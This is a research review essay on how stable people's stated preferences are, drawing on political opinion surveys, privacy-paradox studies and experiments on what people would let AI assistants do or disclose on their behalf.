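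But averaging removes random variation whatever its cause. Suppose Anna leans slightly towards letting AI do things for her, and answers each of 25 permission questions at random, with a 60% chance of saying yes. We would learn little from any single answer. Yet she will say yes to most of the questions in about 85% of surveys, so her overall score will look fairly stable. That would be good evidence that she leans towards AI, but it wouldn't help us establish whether she has a view about her calendar, which is the information her assistant needs.

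Freeder and colleagues tried to get around this by comparing people. If vague questions cause the instability, everyone's answers should be about equally unstable. General political knowledge made only a modest difference, with correlations rising unevenly from 0.57 among the least knowledgeable fifth to 0.67 among the most knowledgeable. Knowing where the presidential candidates stood on the same four questions mattered far more. Even after averaging, the correlation was only 0.36 among people who got all four wrong, compared with 0.88 among those who placed the candidates correctly on all four. Freeder and colleagues conclude that only about 20 to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues.

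That is a serious problem for Achen's account, though it doesn't show that knowledge makes opinions stable. People who care about an issue may find out where the candidates stand, but others may adopt their party's position and then give very stable answers without having thought much about the question. It's hard to see an equivalent for calendar access, where there may be no party line to adopt.

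### Answering from whatever comes to mind

Zaller and Feldman argue that most people have reasons, or "considerations," for leaning both ways on most issues. They reject the assumption that a person has either one true opinion or none. Someone answering a question averages the considerations on her mind at that moment, and those she has thought about recently are more likely to be there. If she rarely thinks about the subject and has to answer quickly, she may have only one in mind.

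One of their respondents, a teacher, emphatically wanted more government spending in May because schools were in crisis. In June the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention schools. The teacher seems to have had two opinions and noticed only one at a time, rather than having no opinion or misreading the question.

Suppose Anna has ten considerations about letting an AI book her travel. Nine are in favour and one is against, such as a friend's assistant having once booked the wrong airport. If she answers from one consideration drawn at random each time she is asked, she says yes 90% of the time, and two of her answers match 82% of the time. Someone with a fixed view who gives the wrong answer by mistake one time in ten would have the same match rate. If Anna has six considerations in favour and four against, her answers match 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²),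 close to the 50% expected from someone who has no view and tosses a coin. A researcher who asked everyone twice would need about 2,500 people to tell 52% from 50% with reasonable confidence.

Thinking longer makes people's answers much more stable only if their considerations strongly favor one side. If Anna thinks of three different considerations instead of one and goes with the majority, she will always say yes when the split is nine to one in favor. When it is six to four, she will say yes two thirds of the time, and two answers will match 56% of the time, barely more often than if she thought of only one consideration each time. Zaller and Feldman use similar reasoning to explain why people who follow politics closely give more stable answers.

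### Evidence beyond the answers themselves

Asking Anna the same question a thousand times wouldn't show whether she has a fixed view but sometimes presses the wrong button, or whether she bases each answer on one reason drawn at random from ten, nine for yes and one for no. Either way, she says yes 90% of the time, and her answers come in no particular order. A researcher needs another kind of data to tell the two explanations apart.

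One way to find out whether people have a view before they are asked is to ask for their reasons. In 1987 interviewers put three policy questions to 457 people, and to 360 of them again a month later. They asked half the participants, straight after each answer, what had gone through their minds. Zaller and Feldman compared these remarks with the answers. When all of a person's remarks across the two interviews favoured the same side, 87 to 96% of answers stayed the same, depending on the question. When the remarks were evenly divided, 50 to 59% did, though there were only 7 to 11 such people per question.

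People gave those remarks after answering, so some may have been defending what they had just said. The other participants avoided this problem by discussing the question before they answered it, and the pattern was weaker among them (73 to 88% against 54 to 63%). Zaller and Feldman attribute this to errors in classifying the remarks, which were more common in this group. They may be right, but the weaker figures may also be closer to the truth.

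Remarks from a single interview barely predicted who would change their answer. The researchers saw the conflict only when they put both interviews together, as with the teacher. So asking Anna whether she has mixed feelings about an AI reading her email may not help much, because she may not notice them on any given day.

Researchers can also bring a consideration to mind before asking a question and see whether the answer changes. In a Cold War experiment, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters work in the United States. When interviewers first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia, which most people favoured, the figure rose to 73%. Random slips in answering can't explain that rise because they don't depend on the previous question. In another experiment that Zaller and Feldman describe, an earlier question shifted opinion by an average of 19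 percentage points among people who said that the issue mattered to them and that they had mixed feelings about it. It had no effect on anyone else. People with no view who answer at random shouldn't show that pattern either, so this is probably the best evidence for the sampling account.

The account did fail one test. If answers are unstable because people consult too few considerations, making them stop and think should stabilise their answers, but it did not. Among people who knew little about politics, the retest correlations for the three questions were 0.45, 0.43 and 0.53 when they had to discuss the issue first, against 0.68, 0.56 and 0.79 when they answered normally. Asking people for reasons may make them think of what is easy to put into words and overlook how they feel. Zaller has since acknowledged that his theory overlooks some attitudes that are harder to shape and that people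 may be unable to express in a survey.

Another explanation is that only the people who answered in the normal way had an explicit option to say that they weren't interested in the issue. Among the least informed, 38% gave no opinion when they had this option, compared with 4% when they didn't. Among the best informed, the figures were 16% and 3%. Many people with the weakest views had therefore dropped out of the group that answered in the normal way but stayed in the other, which would make the first group look more stable.

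Those percentages may matter more to anyone collecting preferences about AI than the test they spoiled. Up to a third of the least informed people apparently gave an opinion only because they weren't offered a way to decline. A permission screen with only "allow" and "deny" doesn't offer one either, so nobody reading the data can tell which answers came from people who would rather have skipped the question.

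### Whether a changed answer lasts

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, address this dispute by examining what happens after someone changes an answer. If she has a settled tendency and occasionally strays from it, her first and second answers should predict her third equally well. If she has revised her view, the second should predict it better. They tested this on 183 questions that the General Social Survey asked the same adults three times over four years.

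One question was whether a woman who became pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all of these changes were temporary, about half of those people (129) should have given the new answer again in the third interview, but 147 did. So there is evidence of a lasting change of mind for only about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample. Even so, this question showed more lasting change than three quarters of the others, and about 40% of the questions showed no sign of any.

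Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, repeated the exercise with a different statistical method and treated each of the survey's three panels separately. Settled tendencies explained the answers better in 71% of cases and lasting change in 16%. The rest were unclear.

"Settled" is slightly misleading here, because a person who answers by tossing a coin every time also returns to the same baseline, 50–50. The results count against the idea that people constantly revise their opinions, but they are consistent with the accounts of Converse, Achen, and Zaller and Feldman.

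Answers to some questions did show lasting change, including all six about gay rights, in years when prominent politicians were changing their own positions. Confidence in the executive branch also showed lasting change, mostly because a new president took office between two of the interviews. Answers about AI may do the same, since what people mean by "an AI" also changes between interviews.

Four years is also a short time. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, points out that the evidence for settled views comes from short surveys, and that longer ones have found changes after major life transitions. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, found, across 609 questions from seven surveys in five countries, that lasting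 personal change is common but generally small.

### Preferences made during the question

In all of these accounts, people come to the interview with a view or a stock of considerations, except for Converse's respondents who answer as if tossing a coin. Psychologists who study constructed preferences think the question itself often supplies much of what people use to form an answer.

In Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein's classic experiments, many people chose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over a bet with a small chance of a large prize, but then put a higher price on the second bet. Random mistakes would have produced about as many reversals in the other direction, but those were less common. People seem to look mainly at the odds when they choose and mainly at the prize when they name a price. If so, there may be no fact about which bet they prefer until they are asked in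 a particular way.

In a 2003 study, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec had business students write down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars and say whether they would pay that much for each of six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing that they might have to buy at that price. Students with above-median numbers offered 57 to 107% more than the rest, depending on the product. Yet almost all the students valued a cordless keyboard more than a trackball, and the better wine more than the ordinary one.

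Ariely and his co-authors called this coherent arbitrariness, meaning that the differences between someone's answers make sense but their overall level depends on something irrelevant. It would be easy to miss in a survey about AI. Anna might always be more willing to share her calendar than her email, and her email than her bank statements, and so seem to have clear preferences. How much she shares overall could still depend on whether the first screen offered "share everything" or "share nothing".

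The strength of the effect is still in doubt. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the procedure in 2012 and found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. Irrelevant numbers probably influence some valuations, but it would be a mistake to assume that they can double a person's stated valuation.

In Petter Johansson and Lars Hall's 2005 experiment on choice blindness, people looked at two photographed faces and picked the one they found more attractive. The experimenter sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph, then asked why they had chosen it. People missed most of the swaps and gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

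Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg later did something similar with a questionnaire about moral issues, including government surveillance of email and internet traffic. A trick page reversed the meaning of two statements after people had rated them, and 69% of participants accepted at least one of the reversed answers as their own. Many then argued for the opposite of what they had first said.

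People can't be relied on to correct a wrong record of their own answer. Someone who confirms a recorded answer, and even explains it well, may be trusting the record. She may still have had a preference to begin with, but not been paying attention or not expected a researcher to cheat. But if an assistant asks "you said I could read your email, is that right?", a "yes" is weaker evidence of what the person wants than it seems.

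### Whether practice helps

The economist Charles Plott thinks people have real underlying preferences, which they discover through experience, though he accepts that their first answers can be erratic. Matthews, Scarpa and Marsh summarise his argument in *Stability of willingness-to-pay for coastal management*: people facing an unfamiliar decision respond impulsively at first, but their choices become less random as they learn how the decision works and what they care about. For this to happen, they need repetition, feedback on the results of their choices, and a belief that the consequences are real.

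If Plott is right, a developer who gets erratic answers should let people practise and then ask again. But if people construct their preferences each time they are asked, practice may only lead them to construct new ones, or to learn to repeat the first.

Brouwer (2012), in *Constructed preference stability*, tested this in a Dutch postal survey about protecting wildlife in the North Sea. The subject was unfamiliar to many people, and 43% didn't know whether the state of the sea had got better or worse in the past ten years. Some respondents were asked only whether they would pay a given price for marine reserves, while others were then asked about a second price. Two weeks later, both groups answered the same questions again. The people asked about two prices gave more stable and consistent answers. That fits Plott's view, although some people could have remembered their answers after only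 two weeks, and the second question may have made the first answer easier to remember.

Matthews and colleagues allowed more time, surveying past visitors to New Zealand's Coromandel peninsula three times over six months. Each survey asked them to rank six options for managing beach erosion. Their preferences were no more stable between the second and third surveys than between the first and second, although practice should have helped. The researchers can't say whether people were constructing new preferences each time or had no chance to discover the ones they already had. Nobody saw a beach change because of how they had ranked the options, so one of Plott's conditions was missing. It is also missing when a survey asks which tasks an AI may do and no AI then does them.

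The effort people put into choosing may also matter more than how often they choose. Steve Hoeffler and Dan Ariely found in 1999 that preferences became more stable with experience of choosing, and that they were more stable in people who had faced hard choices than in people who had faced easy ones. But Brouwer notes that the people who had faced hard choices were also less certain of what they preferred.

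In the New Zealand surveys, people who said at the outset that they were certain of their choices placed significantly more stable values on the options. A developer could therefore ask Anna how sure she is and give more weight to confident answers. This would discount some answers she made up on the spot, but it might also discount answers from people who had thought hard about the question and found it difficult.

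## Does the gap between privacy concerns and behaviour show unstable preferences?

In a 2006 article about young people on social networks, Susan Barnes popularised the term "privacy paradox" for the gap between people's concern about privacy and their behaviour. This gap could be read as evidence that data-sharing preferences are especially unstable, and that we learn little by asking people whether an AI may see their calendars.

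That conclusion combines three separate claims: that people's concern about privacy doesn't predict what they do with their data, that the value they put on their data depends on how someone frames the question, and that the same person is more concerned in some months than in others. Only the third is about stability over time, and the other two could be true even if it were false. For example, Anna could keep the default settings, whatever they are, on every phone she buys.

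### What people gave away

Spiekermann, Grossklags and Berendt (2001), in *E-privacy in 2nd Generation E-Commerce*, compared what people said about privacy with what they did in an online shop. The 171 people analysed, nearly all students in Berlin, filled in a questionnaire and then shopped for a camera or a winter jacket. An animated sales assistant called Luci offered to ask them 56 questions and recommended products based on their answers. Some questions, such as how photogenic they considered themselves, had little to do with shopping. Everybody had signed a statement that the data would go to an outside organisation, and more than half had read that nobody knew what would happen to it afterwards.

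The researchers classed about 30% of the participants as privacy fundamentalists, who were reluctant to reveal either their identity or their interests. They still answered 86% of Luci's questions, only ten percentage points below the least concerned group.

Concern mattered much more on another page of the same shop. Before the questions began, Luci gave people the chance to leave their home address, without saying why they should. Among the least concerned, 64% did so, compared with 26% of the fundamentalists. Answering the questions got people a better recommendation and leaving an address got them nothing, so it isn't very surprising that worried people drew the line at the address. (Some may also have made up their answers to Luci, although the researchers had asked them to refuse a question rather than lie.)

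Athey, Catalini and Tucker (2017), in *The Digital Privacy Paradox*, studied real choices MIT students made during a digital currency trial in the university community. They found that small incentives got students to disclose private data quite easily, whatever they said about privacy. The best-known incentive was free pizza for friends' email addresses. In the World Economic Forum's *Would you give up your friend's privacy for pizza?* (2017), Athey says that people seem unwilling to take "even very small actions to preserve their privacy".

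Students also had to choose a digital wallet, and the wallets differed in how well they protected privacy. In *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture*, Athey, Catalini and colleagues (2026) put the wallets' features in random order, so some choices took slightly more effort than others. This small difference in effort affected how much privacy students ended up with. Reassuring information about privacy protection, though irrelevant to the choice, made students less likely to avoid surveillance.

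The pizza result is perhaps the least informative of these, because sharing a friend's email address is an odd test of how much someone values her own privacy. The wallet results are harder to dismiss. But both experiments compare what people say with what they do, rather than comparing their answers to the same question at different times.

### The same two gift cards

In *What Is Privacy Worth?*, Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013) offered gift cards to 349 women at a shopping mall near Pittsburgh. One card was worth $10 and anonymous. The other was worth $12, but the researchers would link purchases made with it to the shopper's name. Some shoppers received one card and could swap it for the other, while the rest chose between the two.

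| How the shopper met the choice | Took the anonymous $10 card |
|---|---|
| Held the anonymous card and could swap it | 52% |
| Chose, with the anonymous card listed first | 42% |
| Chose, with the identified card listed first | 27% |
| Held the identified card and could swap it | 10% |

All the shoppers in the table could choose either card, and swapping took only a moment. The researchers assigned them to the groups at random, so the groups should have valued privacy about equally. At least 42% of shoppers (52 − 10) would therefore have left with a different card if they had started with the other one. If starting with a card never made anyone less likely to choose it, about 10% would have chosen anonymity either way, 48% would have taken the extra $2 either way, and the other 42% would have kept whichever card they were given.

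Confusion doesn't explain this, because 96% of a further group took the anonymous card when it was also the one worth $12. The effect of listing order is less certain than the effect of the starting card, since the gap between the two middle groups could just about have arisen by chance.

The gap can look even larger in surveys. In *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?*, Winegar and Sunstein (2019) asked 2,416 Americans to put a price on their data. The median person would pay $5 a month to keep the data private but would demand $80 a month to give access to it. That is 16 times as much, whereas for many goods people ask about twice as much to give something up as they would pay to get it. Participants also demanded more when the researchers mentioned health data than when they mentioned demographic data.

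Acquisti and colleagues quote Shane Frederick, a professor of marketing, who suggested that people may name a high selling price to signal that their dignity isn't for sale, and a low buying price because they reject the idea that they should have to pay for privacy. If so, the $5 and the $80 could both come from one firm opinion. This explanation works less well for the gift cards, because people named no price and had real money at stake.

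Acquisti and colleagues conclude that privacy preferences are malleable but not arbitrary. People seem to construct them partly while answering the question, as with the valuations that Ariely and his co-authors shifted using social security numbers. But each woman at the mall chose only once, so we don't know whether someone who kept the anonymous card would have kept it again six months later. The effect is regular enough that she might well have done so.

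### How well concern predicts behaviour

Most research on the paradox uses surveys to correlate concern with behaviour. The Benton Institute's *Why We're So Hypocritical About Online Privacy* reports that Baruh, Secinti and Cemalcilar pooled 166 of these studies in 2017, with 75,269 participants in 34 countries. People who were more concerned used fewer online services, chose stronger security settings and disclosed less.

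Across 37 studies, the correlation between privacy concern and sharing personal information was −0.13, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to −0.07. If we class half of people as concerned and half as heavy sharers, this correlation means that 43.5% of the concerned half share heavily, compared with 56.5% of the other half. Someone who used a person's concern to guess whether they share heavily would be right 56.5% of the time, while a coin toss would be right 50% of the time.

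Dienlin, Masur and Trepte, in *A longitudinal analysis of the privacy paradox*, calculate that a study needs 762 people to detect a link that weak 95% of the time. The median study in the pool had 300, and a study of that size would miss the link about four times in ten. Some of the papers that reported a paradox therefore probably had too few participants to detect it.

In 2020 Yu and colleagues pooled the studies again and concluded that the paradox exists, because they found no direct effect of concern on disclosure once their model included people's intentions and how risky they thought disclosure was. Dienlin and Sun (2021), in *Does the privacy paradox exist?*, object that concern may well work by changing people's intentions, in which case including intentions removed part of the effect Yu and colleagues were trying to measure. Dienlin and Sun also found that Yu and colleagues had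 mistakenly rejected a fuller model for fitting badly. That model had a path for every relationship in the data, so it had to fit perfectly, and it did when Dienlin and Sun reran it.

The plain correlation in Yu and colleagues' data was −0.063, with an interval from −0.12 to −0.005. Dienlin and Sun calculate that these data are about four times as likely if there is a small negative correlation, of around −0.10, as they are if there is none. That is only moderate evidence. If correlations between −0.05 and 0.05 count as too small to matter, which is another test that Dienlin and Sun propose, the data don't settle whether concern matters at all. (Dienlin discloses that most of his own earlier studies had also found against the paradox.)

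The newest pooled evidence suggests that the gap depends partly on which behaviour researchers count. *Taking Stock of Social Media Privacy* combines 79 studies from 2016 to 2025, with 51,086 respondents. Trust was associated with using social media and disclosing information there, while concern and a feeling of control were associated with targeted steps to protect privacy. In *Disentangling the Paradox of the Privacy Paradox on Social Media*, Wang, Dienlin and Metzger (2026) report that the 2017 analysis found concern unrelated to how much people used social media, but related to what they shared and how they protected themselves. Their account is milder than the Benton Institute's summary of the same analysis, which says that worried people are careless on social media.

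Wang and colleagues surveyed 1,398 American adults and found that people who were more concerned about privacy did more to protect it, both from other users and from companies and governments. The researchers had expected people who were cynical about privacy to worry but do nothing, yet the link was stronger among them.

The evidence on AI products is mixed. Wang and colleagues cite one study in which people who worried more about voice assistants disclosed no less to them. In another, worried smart speaker owners more often switched the devices off during private conversations or deleted recordings. A researcher who measured only speaker ownership would miss these precautions and see a contradiction between the owners' concerns and their behaviour.

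None of these correlations measures stability. Adults' height hardly changes, for example, but it would be a poor predictor of how much they post online. A weak correlation is a reason for a developer not to infer Anna's permissions from her general level of worry, but it doesn't show whether she would report the same worry next year.

### Following the same people

Dienlin, Masur and Trepte analysed answers that the same 1,403 Germans gave in May 2014, six months later and in May 2015. Six questions measured their privacy concerns about other people and institutions. Respondents also said how often they disclosed ten kinds of information online, such as their address or medical details, and how sensible they thought disclosing each kind was.

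The correlations between waves are enough to apply Heise's three-wave method, which separates reliability from the stability of the underlying view:

| Measure | Retest correlation, six months | Retest correlation, one year | Reliability | Stability over one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern about privacy | 0.79 and 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Attitude to disclosing specific information | 0.59 and 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
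| Reported disclosure | 0.62 and 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.98 |

The correlation between people's answers about privacy concern was almost the same over a year (0.78) as over six months (0.79). It should have been clearly lower over a year if their concern had been drifting. These correlations give a reliability of 0.80 (0.79 × 0.79 / 0.78), which implies very little lasting change. Average concern barely moved, from 3.67 to 3.59 on a five-point scale. By this measure, privacy concern is more stable than most of the attitudes in the General Social Survey and much more stable than people's choices between lotteries.

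The gap between concern and behaviour is real, but we can tell from these numbers that unstable concern does not cause it. Unreliable measures shrink a correlation by a factor equal to the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Given a reliability of 0.63 for disclosure, concern would need a reliability of about 0.11 for unreliability alone to reduce a true correlation of −0.5 to the observed −0.13. Its actual reliability is 0.80. Correcting the observed correlation for both reliabilities strengthens it only to −0.18.

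There are several reasons not to apply the 0.97 to a permission for one app. The measure of concern combines six questions, and averages of several questions are steadier than single answers, as they were for political opinions. Attitudes to disclosing specific information, which are closer to what an assistant needs to know, were the least stable of the three. Disclosure was self-reported, and self-reports of routine behaviour are often inaccurate. Of the 3,278 people who completed the first wave, those who stayed to the end and met the conditions for analysis may have been unusually consistent.

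The panel also shows whether people's behaviour changes with their concern. Dienlin and colleagues split each person's answers into a usual level, based on all three waves, and a departure from it in a given wave. People who were usually more concerned than others disclosed slightly less (a correlation of −0.09). People who were more concerned than usual in the first wave also disclosed slightly less than usual in that wave (−0.10). But neither a rise in concern nor a rise in disclosure predicted a change in the other six months later.

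Those departures from the usual level seem to reflect real but temporary changes in how worried people were, which the three-wave method counts as error. Careless answering is an unlikely explanation, because answers to the six concern questions agreed very closely within a single wave.

Something similar can happen after a public scandal. Dienlin and colleagues cite a study of online searches that found interest in privacy rose after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance in 2013, then returned to its old level within two weeks. Tests six months apart would normally miss such a brief change. If an assistant asked Anna about her calendar at such a time, it might record an unusually strict answer and keep applying it long afterwards.

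### General worries and particular requests

The legal scholar Daniel Solove argues that the gap between privacy concerns and behaviour is not a paradox. *Context-Contingent Privacy Concerns and Exploration of the Privacy Paradox* (Merlo, 2025) summarises his view that an attitude to privacy is a broad valuation across many situations, while behaviour is a choice about particular risks in one situation. For example, someone can think privacy is very important and still tell a shop their jacket size.

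The German panel's results support him. General privacy concern correlated at only −0.09 with disclosure, but people's attitude to disclosing ten specific kinds of information correlated at 0.66 with how often they disclosed them. The second figure is probably somewhat inflated, because the two sets of questions were parallel and people may have called it sensible to disclose what they had just said they disclosed. But that seems unlikely to explain most of such a large difference.

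*Rethinking the Trade-Off*, a review of 119 studies, examined whether researchers had measured the costs of disclosure and disclosure itself on matching dimensions of privacy. A mismatched study might ask people about companies collecting data and then count what they tell their friends. The measures were mismatched in 66% of the studies that found no significant link between the two, compared with 32% of those that found one.

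Solove's distinction also fits Luci's shop fairly well, since the most worried customers guarded their addresses but talked freely about cameras. It doesn't fit the customers who had said they were specifically worried about revealing their identity. Of these, only 1 of 14 gave an address after reading about their rights under European law, but 7 of 20 did after reading the much harsher privacy statement. With so few people, this could be a fluke, and Spiekermann and colleagues call for more research on it.

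The gift card experiment is a bigger difficulty for Solove's argument. All the shoppers faced the same specific choice, with the same $2 and the same purchase records at stake, yet the card they already held changed what many of them did. His argument can explain why general concern predicts particular acts badly, but it can't explain why a specific valuation changes with the framing.

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains more fully what makes situations different. She argues that people object to a flow of information only when it breaks the norms of the setting. Those norms depend on five things: the type of information, whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it, and on what terms. Anna may be glad for an assistant to check her calendar and tell her dentist that she is free on Thursday, but appalled if it uses the same calendar to tell her employer why she was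 away on Tuesday. If she gave those two answers every time, her preferences would be stable but dependent on context.

Some evidence suggests that the terms of sharing matter in their own right. *Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data* finds that people are reluctant to share data when they are thinking about the recipient making money from it in a secondary market. Neither the larger number of parties with access nor any extra risk explained the reluctance. We would expect this if people think that agreeing to share their data does not include agreeing to its resale. The higher price that people put on health data in Winegar and Sunstein's survey is also consistent with the terms mattering, because the type of information had changed.

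Contextual integrity explains the gift card result no better than Solove's argument does. The information, the shopper, the sender, the recipient and the terms were the same whichever card she held first. If anything that changes an answer can count as context, no result could count against the theory, so it doesn't help to reply that holding the anonymous card makes anonymity feel like the norm. The theory is useful only if researchers specify beforehand which of the five features differs. Merlo reviewed 179 studies of privacy and new technologies and found that only a few specified all five.

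### Defaults and missing information

Another defence of stated preferences is that people can't act on them. They may not know what they are giving away, or the protective option may be hard to find, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what they want. The Benton Institute cites estimates that people share nearly 40% of Facebook content under the default settings, and that privacy settings match users' expectations only 37% of the time. A system that inferred people's wishes from those settings would be wrong more often than right.

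The wallet experiment at MIT also supports this defence, because tiny differences in effort changed how much privacy students got. Ignorance seems to explain less than effort and defaults do, since Luci's customers had signed a statement about where their data would go, and shoppers at the mall were given a sheet describing each card before they chose. In *Why Are Privacy Preferences Inconsistent?*, Svirsky (2018) likewise reports that neither ignorance nor a lack of concern for privacy fully explains how people behaved in his online experiment.

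Some people still switch away from a default. Half of the female shoppers who started with the anonymous card gave it up for $2, and a tenth of those who started with the identified card paid $2 to switch. The choices of those who switched are better evidence of what they wanted than the choices of those who kept the card they were given.

Defaults can also make stable preferences look unstable. Suppose an app preselects "share" in January and "don't share" after a redesign in June. If people responded as they did to the gift cards, at least 42 in 100 would end up with a different setting, even if nobody had become more or less worried about privacy. Anyone comparing the two sets of records would need to know about the redesign before concluding that people had changed their minds.

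## What do people say they would let AI do and see, and what does the answer depend on?

Leaving a detail out of a survey question can change people's answers, much as changing a default in an app can change their settings. Most studies of what people would let AI do question each person only once, so we can learn from them which details an answer depends on, but not whether it lasts. Researchers who repeat a question without keeping those details the same may record a change of mind when respondents have only pictured a different task.

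### Which tasks people would hand over

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. The survey had 45 tasks, five in each of nine areas of life, and each person saw one randomly chosen task per area. For each task, people said how much of it they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, from "none" (0) to "the entire amount" (4).

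The average was highest for travel (2.40) and communication (2.37) and lowest for mental health (1.51). People wanted no AI at all in 32% of the answers about mental health, compared with 10% for travel. The other six areas averaged between 1.93 and 2.26, but answers within an area could vary widely. For personal finance, 19% of answers were "none" and 17% were "the entire amount". The general public would probably hand over less, since 62% of this sample had a positive attitude to AI and more than half used a chatbot at least daily.

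Trust was the strongest predictor of how much people wanted to delegate to AI. Each extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with 0.47 points more delegation. This isn't very informative, because trusting an AI to complete a task and wanting it to do the task are nearly the same judgement. People also wanted AI to do more if they had already used it for that task (0.16 points) or expected to save money (0.07 per point). They wanted it to do less if they worried that life would become less exciting or fulfilling (0.08 per point). General attitude to AI had no clear link with people's answers once the statistical model included these opinions about the particular task.

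Wheeler and colleagues also asked people to describe in their own words how the AI should work. In about 66% of the usable answers, people wanted it to help; in 48%, they wanted it to do the task or act for them; and in 26%, they wanted both. One person wanted an AI to find an appointment time but check with them before confirming it. The researchers conclude that people often favour "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a human keeps the final say.

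There is limited evidence that people want the final say. Only 8.8% of answers explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override what the AI did. But the question didn't mention approval, and some people may have taken it for granted, so the share who want a veto could be much higher. A survey would have to ask directly to find out.

People seem to want a similar mix at work. Wheeler and colleagues built on a 2025 audit by Shao and colleagues, which covered 844 tasks in 104 American occupations. Workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI, and for nearly half the tasks they wanted more human involvement than experts thought technically necessary. Asking about whole occupations instead of individual tasks would have hidden much of this. Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues point out in *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (2026) that workers find some tasks in the same role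 more meaningful than others.

The largest study covers social roles. *Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed a 2023 survey of 30,994 internet users in 35 countries. On average across countries, 76% said they would use an AI companion, 61% would talk to a chatbot about their mental health, 50% would let an AI teach their child and 45% would let an AI doctor diagnose them.

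Mental health came second of four uses in the international survey and last of nine in the American one. The samples and years differed, but the wording may explain much of the contrast. The international survey asked about talking through "a minor mental health challenge", while the American one asked how much of a task such as emotional distress support an AI should do. Someone could agree to the first and answer "a little" to the second. In the American survey, 68% of answers about mental health gave AI at least a little of the task, which is not far from the international survey's 61%. The popular "companion" was also described as helping with day-to-day tasks, which sounds closer to an assistant than a friend.

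People who accepted AI in one role tended to accept it in the others, and a single general willingness to delegate fitted the four answers well. Still, in Yankouskaya and colleagues' model, about half of the variation that the predictors left unexplained came from the same person answering differently about different roles, rather than from differences between countries or between people. Some of that must reflect a real distinction between roles, such as teacher and doctor, and some is probably careless answering. Separating the two would require asking the same question twice.

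### Why worry about data predicted so little

Wheeler and colleagues asked how concerned people were that their data would reach third parties, or that the AI would infer sensitive things about them. In the full model, this concern had no link with how much they wanted the AI to do. Each extra point of concern went with a change of 0.003 points, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.04. The averages for six of the areas show how loosely the two go together:

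| Area | How much people wanted AI to do (0–4) | Concern about data (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | 2.26 | 2.34 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 3.32 |
| Work | 1.96 | 3.09 |
| Physical health | 1.95 | 3.16 |
| Creative work | 1.93 | 2.46 |
| Mental health | 1.51 | 3.32 |

People were equally concerned about their data in finance and in mental health, but they wanted AI to do considerably more in finance. They were much less concerned about their data in creative work than in physical health, but they didn't want AI to do more in creative work than in physical health.

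Privacy could still affect delegation despite this result. Worry about data may make people trust the AI less, and that effect would then appear in the model as an effect of trust. Dienlin and Sun found this kind of problem in a study of disclosure. The model also compares answers within each area, so it can't show whether people keep AI out of an entire area because the data there are sensitive.

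Question order may have mattered too. For each task, people said near the start how much they wanted the AI to do, and they answered the privacy questions at the very end. On the first task, at least, many may not have been thinking about their data when they made that choice.

Wheeler and colleagues interpret privacy as one consideration among several rather than a veto, which seems reasonable. Developers need to ask about delegation and data sharing separately, because Anna may be keen for an AI to do her accounts but very worried about who else will see them.

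### What an agent may pass on

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *It's My Agent, Not Me*, tested which details people would let an AI disclose. They gave 169 Americans scenarios in which someone shares private information, such as telling a mutual friend about the new routine of a woman who has survived domestic violence. Each scenario came with nine versions of the message, from a vague one about "a friend of mine" to a detailed one that named her. People marked each version as acceptable or not. Some imagined the sender writing the message and others imagined the sender's AI agent sending it automatically. (This compares an agent with the sender in person, so we don't know whether people would be just as wary of a human secretary.)

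The AI made no clear difference to how many messages people accepted overall, but it made them less tolerant of identifying details. In an exploratory analysis, recipients accepted messages that named the sender 28 to 30 percentage points less often when the sender's agent shared the sender's own information. For information about a third person, the drop was 13 to 15 points. But recipients accepted detailed messages about an unidentified third person 14 to 16 points more often from an agent. A single question about whether agents may share personal information would have combined these cases and hidden both effects.

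People's general need for privacy also mattered only for some messages. When a message about a third person fully identified them, people with a strong need for privacy accepted it 15% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a weak need. When it identified nobody, both groups accepted it about 72% of the time.

Guo and colleagues compared each person's judgements across pairs of scenarios and found that 36% differed on average. Some of that difference is probably error rather than context dependence. If people make mistakes in one judgement in ten, the calculation used for the January and June answers about email implies that their real preferences differ between two scenarios in about 28% of judgements. If they make mistakes in nearly one in four, mistakes alone would produce the 36%. Mistakes are unlikely to explain the whole difference, since people as a group accepted more messages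 in some scenarios than in others. But the researchers didn't repeat any scenarios, so the true share is unknown.

In Zhang, Zhang and colleagues' *Autonomy Matters* (2025), 450 Americans used an agent instead of imagining one. Each person supplied three facts the agent would need for a work meeting or a family trip, and three they wanted to keep from the other people there. The agent then spoke for them in a group chat with two simulated colleagues or relatives. Depending on the group, the agent had all six facts, only the three it needed, or none. Its autonomy also varied: it asked for approval of every message, asked only when software flagged a message as sensitive, or sent everything without asking. Each of the nine combinations had 50 people.

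Among people who approved every message, privacy concern was 2.1 points higher on a seven-point scale when the agent had all the facts than when it had none. When the agent asked for approval of only flagged messages, the gap was 0.2 points. Zhang and colleagues think this middle level of autonomy is a promising way to ease the tension between personalisation and privacy.

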